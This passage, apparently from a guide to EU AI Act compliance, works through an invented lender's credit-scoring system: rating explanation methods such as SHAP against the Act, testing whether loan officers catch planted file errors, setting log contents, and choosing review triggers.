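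The latest draft is a questionnaire for deployers. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how their use of a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, and to send the results to the market surveillance authority. They must complete the assessment before they start using the system, and update it when the facts change. In the text that the EU adopted in 2024, this duty covers deployers of credit-scoring systems, so the lender should plan for it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced the draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version.

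### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Without an applicable standard, a provider has to choose its own measures and defend the choice. Sovrano and colleagues designed their scores to help with that choice. They rated ten post-hoc methods on a scale from 0 to 1, and SHAP scored highest for Article 86. They selected the ten from more than 100 methods by keeping those cited in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys.

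A legal expert among them first decided which properties each article demands. A mandatory property has a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The researchers then rated every method from 1 to 5 on every property. Within a category such as faithfulness, the score is

Σ(λ × rating) / Σλ

with each rating divided by 5. The overall score is the plain average of the categories that the article requires. For Articles 13 and 14, SHAP's faithfulness works out as follows:

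| Property | Weight | SHAP's rating | Weight × rating / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that influenced the output | 0.75 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Misses none that did | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Covers the model's whole reasoning | 0.75 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Total | 2.5 | | 2.20 |

Dividing 2.20 by 2.5 gives 0.88. The paper says only that these articles require "reasonable" coverage of the reasoning, but 0.75 is the weight that reproduces its result.

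Robustness has two mandatory properties, stability and resistance to manipulation. SHAP scores 4 on each, so its robustness score is 0.80. The two articles set no limit on complexity, so the overall score is the average of the other two categories, (0.88 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.84.

SHAP ranks first. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to help extract if-then rules from a model, gets 0.70. Partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one input, get 0.65. LIME gets 0.30. Because the researchers divide by 5, a method with none of the properties would still get 0.20, so LIME is only 0.10 above the minimum.

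The arithmetic is transparent, but the ratings it uses are judgments. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT propose the ratings, then checked them against the literature and changed every one. They say the ratings are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods, and they do not treat a score as proof of compliance.

They also varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the ranking did not change. They did not do the same for the ratings, which are easier to dispute. They rated SHAP 4 for stability because its values are usually stable for a fixed model and case. However, the two runs by Hwang and colleagues gave different main reasons for the same refused loan. If SHAP had a 1 for stability, as LIME does, its overall score would fall to 0.69, just behind RuleSHAP. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness apply only to exact values, not to the usual estimates.

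### A good score for an uninformative explanation

SHAP gets 0.84 whether it explains the invented lender's four rows or a combination of very deep decision trees. Yet Günther and colleagues proved that, for trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values can give the user no information about how the model treats anyone else.

The theorem does not contradict the ranking, because such an explanation can still be faithful for the one applicant it covers. But under Article 14, overseers should also understand a system's capacities and limitations, which concern more than one case. A provider that picks SHAP for its score would therefore need further evidence about its own model, such as a limit on tree depth or the checks on an explanation card.

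The ranking also leaves out the alternatives to post-hoc explanation. Sovrano and colleagues exclude readable models that make the predictions themselves, such as scorecards, even if an officer could easily follow them. The framework does not cover calibration or warnings about unusual cases either. A provider that has already decided it needs an explanation algorithm can use the framework to choose which one to consider first.

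One piece of their advice seems risky. They suggest that providers could show users simple rules or decision trees and keep the SHAP analysis in the technical file. But they rate a decision tree that imitates a black box only 2 out of 5 for naming just the inputs that mattered. The officer, who has to act on the explanation, would get the less faithful version. A provider that simplifies what she sees should test the simplified version too.

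### Guiding questions for a recruitment system

Punzi and colleagues start from the legal text rather than a list of algorithms. Their toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist, with questions that a provider answers while designing and building a recruitment system. They developed it with the software and compliance teams of a partner bank. The group first agreed on terms and on one concrete system, then wrote the questions together, and finally looked for evidence that a provider could not obtain.

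The provider in the example relies on another company's language model, so it will probably be unable to answer some of the questions. The unanswered questions show what the provider has to request from the model's developer or find out by testing.

For the assistant that overlooked the PostgreSQL experience, a provider could ask itself questions such as these:

- Can the recruiter see the text that the model received, next to the original CV?
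- Has anyone tested whether the stated reasons change when the evidence in a CV changes?
- Will the developer announce a new version of the model early enough for the provider to repeat its tests?

The approach's weakness is that a team can answer every question fluently without measuring anything. Punzi and colleagues leave an empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work. They also caution that the technical requirements are only a first level of conformity, since full compliance depends on how the organisation using the system runs its procedures.

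### Checklists and tests of human oversight

The same problem is more serious for oversight, because the Act concerns what people are able to do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways to check compliance.

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This check is cheap enough for a small company. But even when every item is met, the overseer could still approve every recommendation without reading the file.

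In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while testers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. Testers can also compare versions of a screen or a training course. Such tests need time and people who know how to run experiments, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new test.

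The paper suggests starting with the checklist and running an empirical test if the checklist gives no clear answer. For the lender, this seems to rely too much on the checklist. A completed checklist usually looks clear, and the experiments with professionals showed that people can keep following a system even when they know it is biased. It would be safer to run at least a small test before the system goes live, and to use the checklist for things an auditor can check by inspection, such as whether the override button works.

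Neither approach settles what counts as a good result. The paper warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation can justify in hindsight whatever it did. The lender can reduce this problem by writing down its pass mark before the test. Because people disagree about what is fair, it will also have to record which definition of fairness it used and why.

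### The lender's compliance file

The file below combines these approaches for the invented lender. "Law" means the Act states the duty, although some duties apply only "where applicable". "Good practice" means the Act does not name the item, even if it would help prove something the Act requires.

| Item | Who | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What "default" means and how to read the 40% | Firm | Law: Article 13 |
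| Accuracy, known limits and, when appropriate, results for groups | Firm | Law: Article 13 |
| Assessment of the technical measures officers need to interpret scores | Firm | Law: Annex IV |
| Number of borrowers and defaults behind each score | Firm | Good practice |
| Tests of any explanation, with the reference case and the worst result | Firm | Good practice |
| Comparison with a readable model | Firm | Good practice |
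| Names, training and authority of the officers who oversee the system | Lender | Law: Article 26 |
| Checks that the input data are relevant and representative | Lender | Law: Article 26 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Lender | Law: Article 27 |
| Test of whether officers catch planted errors | Lender | Good practice |
| The system's automatic logs | Both | Law: Articles 12 and 26 |
| What the officer saw, what she decided and why | Lender | Good practice |
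| Suspension and reporting if the system may create a risk to health, safety or rights | Lender | Law: Article 26 |
| Numerical limits that trigger a review | Both | Good practice |

A file containing only the items marked "Law" could be complete without any direct evidence that any officer interprets the scores correctly. The items marked "Good practice" supply most of that evidence, so an authority that doubts the officers' understanding is likely to ask for something like them. How much evidence is proportionate depends on the system. With the four-row model, for example, the firm can replace the tests of an explanation with a printed copy of the table.

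### Testing the loan officers

The lender takes 100 old files and plants a fault in 20 of them. Eight contain another customer's late instalment, six count the same debt twice, and six belong to people who have just moved to the country and have no credit history. Each fault has a known remedy, so nobody has to argue whether a particular borrower should have defaulted.

Five of the ten officers see only the score, and the other five see the full screen, which also shows the facts behind the score and links to the records. Each officer checks 20 files, so each group has 100 chances to catch a fault. Suppose the officers with the full screen catch 60 faults and the others catch 40. If the full screen made no difference and everyone caught about half, a gap of at least 20 would arise by chance in fewer than 1% of such tests.

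With one officer in each group, the same rates would give 12 catches against 8. A gap of at least that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so the lender could conclude very little. Even the larger test is less certain than the calculation suggests. Careful officers tend to catch more faults than careless ones, so adding officers helps more than adding files.

The lender also has to count how many of the 80 correctly scored files each officer changes for the worse. Otherwise, an officer who distrusts every score would get the best result.

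Officers who know they are taking a test will probably look harder than usual, and real files contain far fewer faults than the test files. The lender can allow for this by later adding a few old files to the normal queue without telling the officers, provided that no real applicant receives a decision based on them. The compliance file should contain the pass mark, the date the lender set it, the results for each screen, and what the lender changed if the officers failed.

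### What to log

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law. A draft standard on logging is further along than the one on transparency. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the logging draft went out for enquiry in May 2026.

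Six months is too short to check the lender's scores, which predict defaults over two years. The lender should keep at least the score, the inputs and the outcome until the two years are over. Data protection law limits how long the lender may hold personal data, so the file should state the retention period and the reason for it.

For each application, a useful entry contains:

- the facts the model used and the record each one came from;
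- the model version, the score and the threshold on that day;
- the explanation or warning on the officer's screen;
- her decision, and her reason if she departed from the score or found something the model lacked.

With this entry, a reviewer can trace the misfiled instalment to its source, find other files with the same mistake, and rerun the old version of the model if the firm has kept it. None of this would be possible if the entry contained only "40%, refused".

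### What triggers a review

The Act requires the lender to stop using the system if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is the most serious trigger, and the lender needs to set its own triggers for earlier warnings.

A high default rate can warn the lender that the score is no longer accurate. Among 200 new borrowers with a score of 15%, the lender should expect about 30 defaults. If the score is still accurate, more than 40 would occur only about 2% of the time, so 41 defaults is a reasonable point at which to investigate. The lender can get a first indication before the two years are up by comparing early missed instalments with those of previous borrowers. This check works only for people who got a loan, so it doesn't cover the 40% row.

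A long run of decisions that follow the score can also be a warning. Suppose the staff test and a sample of past files suggest that about 5% of applications contain something that should change the outcome. The chance that 100 applications in a row contain nothing of the kind is then 0.6% (0.95 to the power of 100). An officer who has followed the score in 100 consecutive cases may therefore have stopped checking, and a supervisor should reread some of her files. The supervisor should not set a quota for overrides, because officers could meet it by reversing sound decisions.

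Some changes should trigger a review before anything goes wrong. A new model version can alter which facts matter, and a new threshold has to go into the letters to applicants. A redesigned screen can hide a warning that officers used to notice. After any of these changes, the lender should repeat the affected part of the staff test. Applicants' successful objections should also trigger a review. If three people in a month prove that a late payment was not theirs, the lender should correct the three files and look for the fault in its records system.
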